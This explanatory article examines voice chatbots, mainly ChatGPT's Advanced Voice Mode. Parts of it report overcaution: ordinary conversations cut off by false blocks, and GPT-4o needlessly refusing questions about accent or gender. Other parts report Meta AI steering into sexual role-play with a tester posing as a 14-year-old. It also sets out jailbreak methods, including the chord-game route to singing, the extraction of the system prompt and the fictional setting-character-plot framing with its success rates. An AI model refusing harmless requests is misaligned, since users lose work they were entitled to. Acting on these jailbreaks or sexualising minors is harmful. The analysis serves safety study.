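| Violations, all blocked | 50,000 | 100 |
| Innocent conversations | 50,000 | 99,900 |
| Innocent conversations blocked | about 2,080 | about 4,160 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 96% | about 2% |

The classifier has the same error rates in both columns. Most of its blocks in the second column are wrong because there are so many more conversations without a wrong voice that it can block by mistake. At these error rates, most blocks would be correct only if more than about one conversation in 25 contained a wrong voice.

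This result depends heavily on the guess about how many test conversations were violations. If only a tenth were, the classifier flagged about 0.5% of the innocent ones. In that case, when one in 1,000 conversations is a violation, about 18% of its blocks would be correct. That is much better than 2%, but most of the blocks would still be mistakes.

OpenAI says its system caught 100% of "meaningful deviations" from the preset voice, but it doesn't define "meaningful" or say how many examples it tested. If the classifier caught all of 100 examples, it could still plausibly miss up to 3% of deviations in general. The examples included other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and various human voices. OpenAI doesn't mention any examples from people deliberately trying to fool the classifier.

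Still, it makes sense for OpenAI to accept many false alarms in order to miss few violations. A classifier of this kind usually gives a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which the system acts. A stricter threshold catches more violations but also interrupts more innocent people. A chatbot that could imitate anyone would be useful for fraud, while an unnecessary interruption is usually just annoying, though it becomes a more serious problem when it happens every few minutes.

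### Harmless conversations cut short

OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that AVM's moderation might refuse too often when people weren't speaking English. In a footnote, the company said this results in "more conversations being disconnected than may be necessary" and called it a matter of product quality and usability.

The voice classifier's scores explain little of the difference between languages. Its recall was 1.0 both in English and in other languages, and its precision outside English was 0.95. If half of the test conversations were violations, it wrongly flagged about 5.3% of the rest outside English, compared with 4.2% in English. The footnote may also refer to transcript moderation, which would be less accurate if the transcriber made more errors in other languages.

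By October 2024, users were complaining on OpenAI's forum that a different voice was interrupting ordinary conversations. In the thread *My guidelines wont let me talk about that/ BUG*, they say the voice spoke the sentence in the title, after which the chatbot apologised and carried on. This happened to people discussing physics, code or X-ray images, and to several practising Spanish or Italian. Starting a new conversation helped one user for a few minutes.

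Other threads contain similar reports. In *Advanced audio mode constantly keeps flagging my input*, a user describes asking ChatGPT for the most nutritious way to prepare broccoli. Halfway through its answer, ChatGPT said the topic was against its policy. In *Frustration with Over-Censorship in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode*, a user reports getting a warning every minute or two while trying to talk about Roman emperors.

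Some users suspected that the language they spoke caused the problem. One found it worse in German and guessed that ChatGPT was transcribing the German as nonsense and then flagging it. Another, in *Advanced voice mode constantly interrupting me*, also had more trouble in foreign languages but suspected background noise from a headset microphone. The broccoli cook, however, had tried English, Finnish and Tagalog and found no difference.

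The different voice suggests that a separate program caused many of these interruptions, since a model that refuses because of its training would normally do so in its usual voice. Users couldn't find out which program it was. Bad transcripts would explain the extra trouble with German. The voice classifier ignores the topic, so it would explain why conversations about harmless topics were interrupted. In that case, the announcement about guidelines was misleading, and searching the conversation for a forbidden subject wouldn't have revealed the cause.

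The Spanish learner's experience fits the voice classifier fairly well. 0x4d44 could usually talk for about 45 minutes before the interruptions started, and then got roughly one a minute until the daily hour ran out, even though the stories were still about scarecrows, fountains and enchanted forests. False alarms at a constant rate would have been spread across the whole hour, so something must have changed as the session went on. The blogger also occasionally heard a different voice start to answer ChatGPT's questions. If the model was drifting away from its preset voice in long sessions, some of the blocks may have been correct, even though the user had done nothing wrong.

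None of this shows how common false blocks were, because people seldom post on a forum about conversations that went smoothly. A contributor who had seen similar problems with another OpenAI model pointed out a further bias: users notice at once when a safety system blocks something harmless, but not when it misses something it should have blocked. This is less true of the voice classifier, since most people would notice a chatbot talking in their own voice.

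OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) say that GPT-Live-1.1 transcribes multilingual conversations better, which should reduce false blocks if the German speaker guessed correctly. Better transcripts would not stop a classifier from mistaking the chatbot's own voice for someone else's.

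## How did people get ChatGPT to sing?

Users got ChatGPT to sing within days of OpenAI opening Advanced Voice Mode (AVM) to subscribers in September 2024, despite an instruction not to sing and a filter meant to block music. Three performances drew attention. AJ Smith, an AI architect at the financial data company S&P Global, sang the Beatles' "Eleanor Rigby" with it. The technology site Ars Technica, which interviewed Smith, got it to sing "Happy Birthday". Pliny the Liberator, who jailbreaks chatbots as a hobby, posted a recording of it performing "WAP".

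### The duet

Smith proposed a game in which he would play "the four pop chords", a sequence used in many hits, and ChatGPT would shout out songs "for me to sing along with those chords", as Futurism quotes him. Smith was supposed to do the singing, while ChatGPT only had to call out titles, which no rule forbade.

As the game went on, ChatGPT began shouting along with the words, and after a few songs it was singing too. Smith then recorded the two of them performing "Eleanor Rigby".

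Smith may have discovered the workaround by accident. Futurism presents the game as his way around the rules, and he was clearly delighted with the result, but by his own description the singing came later and he hadn't asked for it.

"Eleanor Rigby" is a slightly odd choice for a four-chord game because it relies mostly on two chords, E minor and C. Smith had told ChatGPT which chords to expect, and a language model can list four-chord hits from that description alone, so it may not have been matching songs to the guitar by ear. A reviewer at Nerds Chalk played a guitar to AVM that autumn and found that it couldn't name the instrument.

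### "Happy Birthday" and "WAP"

Less is known about how Ars Technica got its song. The word "coaxing" suggests that ChatGPT refused at first and then complied, rather than joining in unasked. "Happy Birthday" was also a fairly harmless song to get, given the 2015 ruling on its words.

AVM had sung "Happy Birthday" before. Weatherbed's *Watch ChatGPT's new voice mode sing, mimic accents, and correct pronunciation* collected clips from the first days of the limited trial in the summer of 2024, including a blues version of the song. The ban was therefore failing some of the time even when only a small group had access. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT Advanced Voice mode* nevertheless said that AVM would not sing "no matter how you ask", while listing beatboxing among the things people had already got it to do.

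Pliny's recording, posted on 27 September, was the most deliberate of the three. Two days earlier, he had published what he said were AVM's instructions. The feats he listed with the recording, including singing and an impersonation, match several of the prohibitions in those instructions. He used Maple, one of the preset voices, but didn't explain in the post how he had done it. Futurism suspected "some crafty prompting" and wrote to ask him.

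A viewer can't work it out from the recording either. Beebom found that AVM followed custom instructions, which are notes that users save in their settings about themselves and the answers they want. Someone could put a lot of persuasion there, or earlier in the conversation, before they start recording.

All of this evidence consists of recorded clips and the accounts of people who succeeded. Nobody counted the failures, though two reviewers mentioned their own. The one at Nerds Chalk couldn't get AVM to sing, and the one at Beebom got only refusals. Many other people presumably failed and posted nothing.

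The recordings show that AVM could sing despite the ban, but they provide almost no evidence of how easily people could get it to. If 10,000 subscribers had each tried once in the first week and one attempt in 500 had worked, there would have been about 20 songs, more than enough to supply the clips that made the news. The same few clips might also have appeared if half of all attempts had worked.

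### The leaked instructions

Pliny obtained the system prompt by getting ChatGPT to recite it. King of Computer Media's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode system prompt allegedly leaked* (2024) summarises the text he published on 25 September. The prompt told ChatGPT to be warm, lively and charming, but not overly solicitous or apologetic. It also said not to sing or hum, not to imitate public figures even if the user asked, and, if asked to identify a speaker from a recording, to say it didn't know.

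A chatbot that recites its instructions may be making them up, and Pliny warned that his text could be wrong or incomplete. He had checked it by extracting it again in several new conversations, using different techniques. King of Computer Media found this convincing because ChatGPT could not carry memories from one session to another. However, Digital Trends reports that AVM could recall details of earlier voice conversations, at least during the trial. Even so, a model that invents a long text will usually word it differently each time, so the repetition is some evidence that the text is real.

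Better support comes from a Beebom reviewer who wasn't trying to extract anything. When the reviewer asked for a lullaby, ChatGPT answered that it couldn't "sing or hum". The reviewer hadn't mentioned humming, but the leaked line pairs it with singing. ChatGPT also declined the reviewer's requests to imitate Morgan Freeman and David Attenborough, as the leaked text would require it to.

The exact wording of the ban comes from Pliny, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have confirmed it. OpenAI did confirm the ban itself. In a statement quoted by Digital Trends, it said it had taken several measures "to respect creators' rights", including new filters to stop AVM "responding with musical content including singing".

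Pliny's later record is some reason to trust his copy of the voice prompt. In April 2025 he captured two versions of the system prompt for ChatGPT's typed mode, from before and after OpenAI tried to make the chatbot less sycophantic. According to Willison (2025), OpenAI then explained that one phrase in the older version hadn't caused the problem, and that the change of prompt was a temporary fix. The company would hardly have discussed the phrase if Pliny had invented the text. But this is only indirect evidence about the voice prompt, and there is no official copy to compare it with. In April 2026, Willison wrote that Anthropic was still the only major laboratory publishing the system prompts of its chat products.

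### Why might an indirect approach work?

Nobody has published a test of why the chord game worked. Several explanations are plausible, and more than one could be true.

The simplest explanation is that Smith never asked ChatGPT to break a rule. In his game, it went from calling out titles to shouting words to singing them. Developers teach a model to refuse mainly by training it on requests, so it may be much better at recognising a forbidden request, such as "Sing me a lullaby", than at recognising that its own output has become forbidden. The boundary is also unclear, since shouting lyrics in time with a guitar is already close to singing.

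This explanation fits the duet and Beebom's refusals well, but not "Happy Birthday" if Ars Technica asked for a song outright. Persistence may then be the better explanation, since a user who keeps rewording a request gets many chances at an unlikely answer.

Another possibility is that the music itself prompted ChatGPT to sing. A speech-to-speech model produces sound by continuing what it has received so far. After a few songs, Smith's conversation consisted largely of guitar and singing, so more singing was a likely continuation. GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, and it could have imitated the user's melody in a similar way.

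OpenAI's *Realtime Prompting Guide* (2026), for developers who build products on its speech models, lends this some support. It warns that the model may occasionally produce unwanted background music, humming or rhythmic noises. If these sounds can occur during ordinary speech, it would not be surprising if they occurred more often when someone is playing a guitar. However, the guide covers a later model than the one Smith used, and OpenAI doesn't say what causes the noises.

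The ban may also have competed with other instructions. If Pliny's text is right, OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be lively and charming, which would probably include joining in a musical game. None of the lines that King of Computer Media lists ranks one instruction above another. OpenAI warns in the guide that conflicting instructions make its speech model perform worse, and in later advice on voice prompts it tells developers to rank competing rules. It also reports that small changes of wording can have large effects. In one case, replacing "inaudible" with "unintelligible" improved how the model handled noisy speech. A short line about singing and humming might therefore work well when a user asks for a lullaby but badly when a user starts a singalong.

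The length of the conversation may also matter. The system prompt comes at the beginning and stays the same size as the conversation grows, so the ban makes up a shrinking share of what the model processes. Text chatbots often drift from their instructions in long conversations, and a voice model could do the same. This fits Smith's account, in which ChatGPT obeyed the rule at first and broke it later.

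But Smith's game didn't take very long. A few songs last perhaps ten or fifteen minutes, whereas the blogger who practised Spanish with AVM could usually talk for about 45 minutes before anything went wrong. The conversation is also unlikely to have outgrown the model's context window, the maximum amount of material it can take into account at once. By the time ChatGPT sang, it had been talking for longer and had also heard more songs, so we can't tell from Smith's account which of these mattered.

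### Getting past the filter

These explanations address only why the model sang. For Smith to hear the song, OpenAI's music filter also had to let it through. If, for example, the model sang in one game out of ten and the filter missed half of those songs, the user would hear singing in one game out of twenty.

The filter may have missed the duet because ChatGPT's part was weak and unaccompanied. Smith played the guitar, so its sound reached the system as input, which the filter didn't check. That left only ChatGPT's voice, which had been shouting a few minutes earlier. "WAP" would have been hard to detect for a different reason, because a program that looks for sustained notes might classify rap as emphatic speech.

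The failure to block "Happy Birthday" is harder to excuse, because a filter that can't detect one of the most familiar tunes in the world isn't much use against singing. Perhaps OpenAI had set the filter to react only to instruments or recorded music, or had loosened it or switched it off by the time subscribers got access. The public statement specifically mentions singing, which is some evidence that OpenAI meant the filter to catch a lone voice too.

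### How could someone find out?

An outside researcher could test most of this without ChatGPT, because OpenAI also offers its speech models through an API, which lets developers use them in their own programs with their own system prompts. The researcher could write a ban on singing into the prompt, play the chord game many times, and change one thing at a time. The table shows four versions of the test and the results to expect if the main cause were the music or the length of the conversation.

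| Version of the game | If music draws the model in | If the ban fades with time |
|---|---|---|
| Guitar and singing, from the start | Sings often | Seldom sings |
| Guitar and singing, after 20 minutes of talk about gardening | Sings often | Sings often |
| Spoken lyrics and no guitar, from the start | Seldom sings | Seldom sings |
| Spoken lyrics and no guitar, after 20 minutes of talk about gardening | Seldom sings | Sings often |

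The top and bottom rows help distinguish the two explanations, which predict different results there. If the model sang often only in the second row, both causes would be acting together.

The researcher could also stop in the middle of a successful duet and ask directly for another song. If the model then refused, that would be strong evidence that requests trigger refusals and singing by itself does not. To check for competing instructions, it would be enough to remove the lines about charm and liveliness and see whether the model followed the ban more often. Repeating the ban halfway through would also help, but success would be hard to interpret, since a fresh reminder might overcome either the music's influence or a fading memory of the ban.

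Each version would need many runs. If a model sang in 3 games out of 20 with a guitar and 1 out of 20 without, chance could easily account for the difference.

API experiments can't properly test the filter explanation, because developers can't assume that their audio passes through the same checks as ChatGPT's. Only OpenAI could test it, by running the saved audio of the duet through the filter as it was in September 2024. OpenAI has also replaced its speech models several times since then, so API experiments could show why a current model sings despite a ban, and make one account of Smith's duet more likely, but they couldn't prove that account.

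### Was it a prompt injection?

Ars Technica described Smith's discovery as a form of prompt injection, meaning that he persuaded a model to go against its system instructions. Willison's definition partly supports this, because ChatGPT's system prompt is trusted text and Smith's guitar playing was untrusted input. In the passage that maxime.sh quotes, Willison also reserves the term "jailbreaking" for attacks on "safety filters built into the LLMs themselves", whereas the ban on singing was, as far as anyone knows, mainly a line in the system prompt.

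Taken literally, though, that would make nearly every jailbreak of a commercial chatbot a prompt injection, because nearly all such chatbots have a system prompt. The term would then no longer distinguish cases like the planted YouTube transcript, in which a stranger works against the user. Smith was the user, and he got ChatGPT to break a rule OpenAI had imposed on conversations like his.

Willison himself used the word "jailbreak" when he wrote about AVM's refusal to sing, and the term also points to the right remedy. Stopping the chord game would have required a model that followed the rule even when nobody had asked it to break the rule, or a filter that could distinguish singing from speech. Separating trusted from untrusted material would not have helped, because OpenAI can't stop its users from talking to ChatGPT.

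Smith's game counts as a jailbreak even if he stumbled on the singing by accident. The word describes what an input does, and his game got ChatGPT to produce forbidden output.

### Singing after 2024

Almost all the well-documented workarounds for getting AVM to sing date from its first months. The shortage of later reports is poor evidence that OpenAI had fixed the problem, because by 2025 a chatbot singing a Beatles song was no longer much of a story.

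ChatGPT still produced music that nobody had requested. In its June 2025 warning about stray background music, which Devicebase (2025) reproduces, OpenAI wrote that such sounds "persist", so the fault was older than that update. The company was still investigating. Its 2026 guide recommended that developers with the same problem add a line to the system prompt telling the model not to make sound effects. OpenAI says such instructions can prevent the noises or greatly reduce them, but the same kind of safeguard had failed to keep ChatGPT from singing with Smith.

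Once AVM retires in December, anyone who wants to try the chord game on ChatGPT will have to use GPT-Live. OpenAI's voice help page doesn't mention whether GPT-Live is allowed to sing.

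## What else do people get voice chatbots to do?

Pliny the Liberator listed seven feats with his "WAP" recording, including singing. Advanced Voice Mode (AVM) did some of the others for anyone who asked, and a rival chatbot soon offered more of them as settings.

### Accents

OpenAI doesn't seem to have had a general rule against accents. In the first days of the limited trial in 2024, the writer Cristiano Giardina had AVM imitate a range of regional British accents, and the startup founder Ethan Sutin had it try Bostonian, Cajun, Minnesotan and Southern Californian. VentureBeat's *Uncanny ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode is blowing minds* collected their clips. The reporter, a Midwesterner, found one of the American accents unconvincing and thought it sounded more Japanese American.

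Somebody moving to Glasgow might want a chatbot to speak in a local accent so they can practise understanding people there. OpenAI now advertises voices in different accents and dialects to developers.

Pliny described "race-swapping" the chatbot's voice for the "WAP" recording, and Futurism called the resulting Black accent "crude and uncomfortable". The Russian pelican that Willison requested was also a caricature. It greeted him as "camarada", Spanish for comrade, and then added the Russian "tovarish", so exaggeration alone doesn't explain the difference between the two.

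But a Russian accent comes from speaking Russian, whereas being Black doesn't give anyone an accent. Black people in Atlanta, London and Lagos have different accents, so a model that tries to make a voice sound Black will probably reproduce a stereotype. Here it did so while performing a sexually explicit song, and much of the clip's appeal was comic. American minstrel shows similarly had white performers play Black characters for laughs. This kind of harm can occur even if nobody mistakes the voice for a real person's.

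A provider would struggle to write a rule against clips like the "WAP" one. Banning all accents would also block harmless requests, such as those from the person moving to Glasgow. If the ban covered only racial accents, the model would have to decide which accents those are, and AVM had given Beebom's reviewer an Indian accent without refusing. The "WAP" clip was objectionable because of its combination of accent, song and purpose, which a model can judge only from the whole conversation.

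### Famous people

The leaked system prompt was stricter about public figures, barring AVM from imitating them even if the user asked. During the trial, Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice is out* also said that ChatGPT couldn't mimic famous personalities. It was easier to get AVM to imitate fictional characters. Early users had it play Looney Tunes characters, and Giardina had it impersonate a football commentator in several languages.

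Imitating someone can mean doing an impression of them or cloning their voice. An impressionist copies a person's accent, rhythm and favourite phrases, but the impressionist's own voice is still recognisable. A clone copies the voice itself and can fool people who know the speaker well. OpenAI's voice classifier mainly defends against clones.

The "WAP" clip is poor evidence that AVM could do a good impression. Pliny announced the song as "in the style of Nicki Minaj", who didn't record it. Futurism pointed out the mistake and described the accent, but didn't mention a resemblance to any particular rapper. Pliny also used the preset voice Maple, so the clip isn't an example of cloning.

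A good clone of an ordinary person's voice could be used for crime, which is more serious than the embarrassment a bad impression may cause a rapper. OpenAI warns of fraud and false information if users could upload a clip of someone and have GPT-4o speak in that person's voice. For example, a parent who gets a call asking for money in their daughter's voice has little reason to suspect a chatbot.

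The best-known complaint about a real person's voice in ChatGPT came from Scarlett Johansson and didn't involve a jailbreak. The voice in OpenAI's May 2024 demonstration reminded many listeners of Johansson, who had voiced the AI in *Her*, and she publicly criticised the company. A month later, OpenAI accidentally gave a few users early access to the new voice feature. Willison (2024), in *Accidental GPT-4o voice preview*, noted that the voice they heard clearly wasn't the one from the demonstration.

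A company can also pay for permission to use someone's voice. Meta made deals worth up to seven figures with the actors Kristen Bell, Judi Dench and John Cena so that its chatbot could speak in their voices. OpenAI chose not to offer anything like this in ChatGPT. It describes GPT-Live as designed for "conversation, not voice impersonation" and limits it to predefined voices.

OpenAI's red teamers tested GPT-Live for impersonation without the separate programs that can block its output. According to the system card, they found early on that the model complied with OpenAI's policy on voice cloning and impersonation by default, so the company concentrated on other risks. This suggests that the model itself seldom imitates people, but OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts the testers made or how hard they tried.

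### Thunder, swearing and moaning

The sound effects were probably the least impressive item on Pliny's list. One user with accidental access in June 2024 had already recorded a spooky story with thunder in the background. During the trial, AVM added footsteps to a story, cleared its throat, and imitated applause and an intercom. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new voice mode can bark like a dog* describes a user who asked it to bark, grunt like a pig and cluck like a chicken. It did all three and then laughed without being asked. Another user had it try to sing as a frog, a cat and a dog, which the singing ban did cover.

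If OpenAI had a rule against sound effects, AVM broke it constantly. Most of these noises are harmless, and some are useful, such as thunder in a bedtime story. But a gunshot or a scream could frighten a listener or make a hoax phone call more believable.

Moaning is harder to separate from ordinary speech. When Giardina asked AVM to count to 50 faster and faster, it stopped near the end as if to catch its breath. The transcript showed no breaths, and he concluded that the model had learned the pauses from the way people talk. It could have learned to moan the same way. A provider can't easily remove all such noises, because sighs, laughs and breaths do much to make a speech-to-speech model sound natural.

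Swearing mostly causes offence, which matters more if a child is listening or a company uses the chatbot on its customer service line.

In early 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI gave its chatbot Grok a voice mode that could do all of this openly. Heise's *Grok 3 offers voice mode especially for phone sex and conspiracy stories* reports that Grok could shout, moan and swear, which other companies try to suppress. One of its personalities was called "Unhinged". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI screams louder than the competition* reports that when the AI researcher Riley Goodside kept interrupting Grok, it let out an inhuman 30-second scream and then insulted him.

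Goodside hadn't jailbroken Grok. At launch, its voice mode was a benefit for premium subscribers, who could pick screamed abuse from a list, while ChatGPT users would have needed a workaround to get it. Techzine's *Grok curses and screams as uncensored ChatGPT alternative* treats the cursing as part of Musk's plan to compete with ChatGPT.

### Erotic speech and Meta's borrowed voices

OpenAI restricted erotic speech in AVM more tightly than erotic text. Meta banned explicit content but made an exception for romantic role-play. It also promised the actors whose voices it licensed that it would keep those voices out of sexually explicit conversations.

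Reporters tested this in hundreds of conversations over several months for The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025). They posed as people of different ages and tried both the official assistant, Meta AI, and chatbots that users had created. Meta AI, using Cena's voice, began a graphic sexual scenario with a tester who had claimed to be a 14-year-old girl. Bots with celebrity voices also spoke as characters the actors had played and described romantic encounters. One of these characters was Bell's Princess Anna from Disney's *Frozen*. Disney said it had never authorised this and demanded that Meta stop.

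These tests revealed harm to children, which would have been serious in any voice, and a separate harm to the actors, because listeners heard their voices saying things they had never agreed to say. The actors' contracts restricted such use, according to Nusca (2025), in *Meta changes AI chatbots after report*.

It is less clear whether the testers jailbroke Meta's chatbots. Sources told the newspaper that Meta had introduced the exception for role-play after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the team was being too cautious. An adult who asked for erotic role-play in the default voice was therefore often using the product as Meta had designed it.

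Meta AI often refused requests that might become explicit, or tried to steer young users towards something innocent, such as building a snowman. The testers regularly got past these refusals with a simple follow-up, which fits the definition of a jailbreak even though it took hardly any skill. One Meta employee had warned in an internal note that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts" after a user said they were 13.

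Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative. A spokesman said the scenario was so manufactured that it was "not just fringe, it's hypothetical", and spoke of people who spend hours manipulating the company's products. He has a point about frequency, because the reporters were looking for failures and didn't publish a success rate, so their article doesn't show how many ordinary users had such conversations. But the employee's note makes it hard to believe that a failure took hours. Rarity is also a weak defence because Meta had told parents that its chatbots were suitable for all ages.

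Meta nevertheless stopped accounts registered to minors from using Meta AI for sexual role-play and sharply reduced explicit audio in the licensed voices. The Wall Street Journal later found that Meta AI still often allowed such role-play with users who said they were underage. The new limits depended on the age on the account, so they would presumably have missed a child who had registered as an adult, even if the child told the chatbot their real age.

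Three days after the article appeared on 26 April 2025, Senator Blackburn's office (2025) issued a letter to Zuckerberg that called the conversations "a flagrant violation" of parents' trust and mentioned the celebrity voices. Meta had paid for the voices of Bell, Dench and Cena, but in May the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) complained in another letter that some of its personas "impersonate" them.

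### Grok's adult mode

xAI sold erotic speech as a feature. Grok's voice personalities included "Romantic" and an adults-only one called "Sexy", which imitated a phone sex operator. At launch, they all used the same default female voice, so switching to "Sexy" changed what Grok said and how it behaved but didn't borrow a celebrity's voice.

There is a reasonable case for allowing chatbots to have erotic conversations as an invented character. If an adult knowingly chooses this, it's hard to say who is harmed. People already buy erotic audiobooks and pay for phone sex, and a chatbot at least spares a human operator from unpleasant callers.

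The main objection is that allowing adult material makes illegal material harder to exclude. A crude filter is enough for a chatbot that refuses everything sexual, but a chatbot that allows some sexual material has to distinguish an adult fantasy from one involving a child. In Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* (2025), Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, says that a company without a hard line will have "a more complex problem with more gray areas". Meta's experience supports her view, because its staff had warned that the exception for romantic role-play would expose minors to sexual conversations.

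Grok also has a voice mode for children, with stories and trivia games, according to Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X*. A parent may care less about what the "Sexy" personality will say than about how easily a nine-year-old can switch to it. A product like this relies on its age check to keep children from much of the content that ChatGPT would refuse to produce.

OpenAI still treats sexual content in voice mode as a risk, and its red teamers listed it among the areas that needed more work on GPT-Live. On difficult synthetic spoken requests, AVM scored 0.76 for handling sexual content and GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97. On requests from real conversations, the two were almost level, at 0.96 and 0.97. OpenAI built these tests around AVM's weak points, so the gap may exaggerate the improvement.

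### Guessing who is speaking

Users can also ask a voice chatbot to work out something about a person it hears. For example, someone could record a stranger on a train or an anonymous caller to a radio programme and ask for the speaker's name. In OpenAI's own tests, the released version of GPT-4o correctly refused 98% of requests to identify a speaker.

GPT-4o was supposed to refuse some questions about a speaker's traits and answer others cautiously. OpenAI classed intelligence, religion and criminal history as traits a voice can't reveal, and accent and nationality as traits a listener could plausibly hear. The released model handled 84% of these questions correctly. OpenAI didn't report the two kinds of question separately, so the other 16% could be guesses about criminal history, needless refusals to discuss accents, or a mixture.

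Outside tests suggest that needless refusals were common. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the October 2024 API version of GPT-4o on a large collection of audio tasks. The model refused nearly every question about a speaker's age or gender, and some requests that seem harmless, such as counting the people in a recording. Two of the tasks asked whether the same person was speaking in different clips, and GPT-4o tended to refuse one but answer the other. The researchers suspect that the wording of the instructions made the difference. They weren't trying to get around the refusals, but this inconsistency would help someone who was.

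*HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 audio models on more than 22,000 clips, mostly from public lectures, and checked the models' guesses about the speakers against biographies and other records. The table shows three of the models' results on four traits. The share of correct answers is out of all the questions, so refusals lower it, even though a model that refuses a question might have been able to answer it.

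| Trait | GPT-4o-Audio: refused / correct | Gemini 2.5 Pro: refused / correct | Qwen3-Omni-Flash: refused / correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 63% / 4% | 1% / 94% | 0% / 96% |
| Accent | 54% / 6% | 1% / 54% | 0% / 28% |
| Income | 94% / 0% | 46% / 35% | 0% / 61% |
| Weight | 100% / 0% | 1% / 39% | 0% / 40% |

Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen immediately answered the same question that GPT-4o usually refused. Accuracy fell below random guessing when the researchers supplied only a transcript, so the models were using the sound of the voice. Even so, 61% accuracy on income is not very reliable for an individual. A wrong guess can do as much damage as a right one, for instance if a lender's telephone agent treats a caller as poor without saying so.

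GPT-4o refused 63% of the gender questions but got only 4% right, or about one in nine of those it didn't refuse. Guessing between "male" and "female" would have been right about half the time, so many of the other responses were probably evasive without counting as refusals. GPT-4o also refused more than half of the accent questions, although OpenAI's rule for GPT-4o was to answer them cautiously. If the same rule applied to this version, those were over-refusals.

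But training had not removed GPT-4o's ability to recognise gender. *Hearing Health in Home Healthcare* (2025), a study of signs of illness in patients' voices, used GPT-4o-audio to classify speakers by gender, and the model was right 86% of the time. Its age estimates were also broadly accurate. It isn't clear why the model answered so much more readily than in the other study. The two studies may have used different versions, recordings or wording, or a medical setting may have made the question seem more legitimate.

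### The tester's own voice

When GPT-4o shouted "No!" and continued in a tester's voice, the cause was a fault in the model, and OpenAI reported it as one. It wasn't a jailbreak, because the tester wasn't trying to get the model to imitate them.

Heise's *ChatGPT imitated the user's voice during internal OpenAI tests* repeats Ars Technica's suggestion that background noise had confused the model, much as a prompt injection would. But the noise contained no instructions and nobody had planted it, so this wasn't a prompt injection in the usual sense.

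The fault matters for jailbreaking because it showed that GPT-4o could copy a voice from a short stretch of conversation, without special training on that speaker. A user who wanted a clone would therefore only need to make this behaviour more likely and get the result past the voice classifier. A fraudster would also need a recording of the victim, but many people have posted recordings of their voices online.

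That still falls far short of a demonstrated attack. A rare accident may be hard to cause on purpose, and a few words in roughly the right voice wouldn't be enough for a whole phone call.

### Whose permission?

Pliny counted getting ChatGPT to moan as a triumph, but Grok's subscribers could get the same result by changing a setting. The number of jailbreaks for a product therefore depends partly on how much its maker forbids. If OpenAI allowed swearing tomorrow, getting ChatGPT to swear would no longer count as a jailbreak, though ChatGPT would be no safer or more dangerous than before.

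Imitating real people is different because the person it could harm most may not be a customer. If a company let its users clone any voice, nobody would have to jailbreak the product, but a thief could still use a clone of a woman's voice to persuade her father to send money. She never agreed to the company's terms, so the fact that they allow cloning wouldn't justify the harm to her.

Consent to use someone's voice doesn't cover every use. Cena licensed his voice to Meta, but not for sex scenes with teenagers, so those conversations were still an abuse of it. Comedians imitate politicians without asking, and most people think this is fine because the audience knows who is talking. A chatbot's clumsy impression of a president is close to that comedy, but a clone accurate enough to fool a stranger isn't, even if the chatbot's rules allow it.

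## Do spoken requests get past refusals that typed ones do not?

When someone plainly asks ChatGPT or another leading commercial model for help with a fraud, saying the request aloud instead of typing it usually makes little difference to whether the model refuses. It makes a large difference with a few weaker models. Speaking may also matter when the user makes the request part of a story, though the results conflict.

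There is good reason to suspect that speaking a request would help it get past a refusal. Developers often build a speech-to-speech model by adding audio to a language model that has already learned from text what to refuse. That training protects against spoken requests only if the model processes them much like typed ones.

### OpenAI's comparison

OpenAI tested this before it released Advanced Voice Mode. It used a speech synthesiser to read out the requests from its written safety tests, then ran a classifier on transcripts of GPT-4o's spoken answers. The answers were safe 95% of the time for typed requests and 93% for spoken ones. GPT-4o also avoided needless refusals about equally often, at 81% in text and 82% in audio, so it wasn't keeping its spoken answers safe by refusing more harmless requests.

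Unsafe answers rose from 5% for typed requests to 7% for spoken ones. OpenAI doesn't say how many requests it used, and with a few hundred, a two-point gap could easily be chance. An appendix lists a second set of safety scores, 99% for text and 100% for audio, and OpenAI doesn't explain why they are higher. Both sets support its conclusion that refusals largely carried over to speech.

OpenAI warned that synthetic speech might not represent real users, who vary their intonation, speak with background noise and talk over one another. Grading only transcripts is less of a problem here, because the question is about words. A bigger limitation for jailbreaks is that the scores don't separate plain requests from attempts to get around a refusal.

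### The storytelling experiment

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*, made such attempts in May 2024. They chose 30 forbidden questions, five on each of six topics: illegal activity, hate speech, physical harm, fraud, pornography and violations of privacy. A laptop played the questions in a synthetic voice to a phone running the ChatGPT app, about 10 centimetres away. Two of the researchers labelled whether each reply answered the question. The study took about 1,000 voice conversations.

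ChatGPT answered seven of the 30 direct questions, an attack success rate of 0.233. It answered two of the five questions on each of hate speech, physical harm and pornography, but none on illegal activity or privacy.

The researchers next read out five jailbreaks that had worked well when typed into GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These did worse than no jailbreak, succeeding in five of 150 attempts (0.033). Their length was one reason, because they averaged 422 words and took 171 seconds to speak, and ChatGPT sometimes treated a pause between sentences as the end of the user's turn and replied before it had received the forbidden question. Most of them also got a short refusal even when the attached question was just what 1 + 1 equals. This suggests that the model, or a separate safeguard, recognised the wording of the jailbreaks.

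Shen and colleagues then tried an approach based on advice to fiction writers. They described an imaginary world (the setting), such as a game or a film script, and assured the chatbot that nothing in it was real. They gave the chatbot a role in that world (the character) and rephrased the forbidden question as something the story needed (the plot). These prompts averaged 25 words and took eight seconds to say.

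Three stories of this kind raised the average success rate to 0.778. Fraud was the easiest topic, at 0.933, and pornography the hardest, at 0.467. The researchers took one story apart to find out which elements mattered:

| Version of the story | Questions answered, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Setting, character and plot | 22 |
| Without the assurance that it is harmless | 16 |
| Without the character | 14 |
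| Plot only | 9 |

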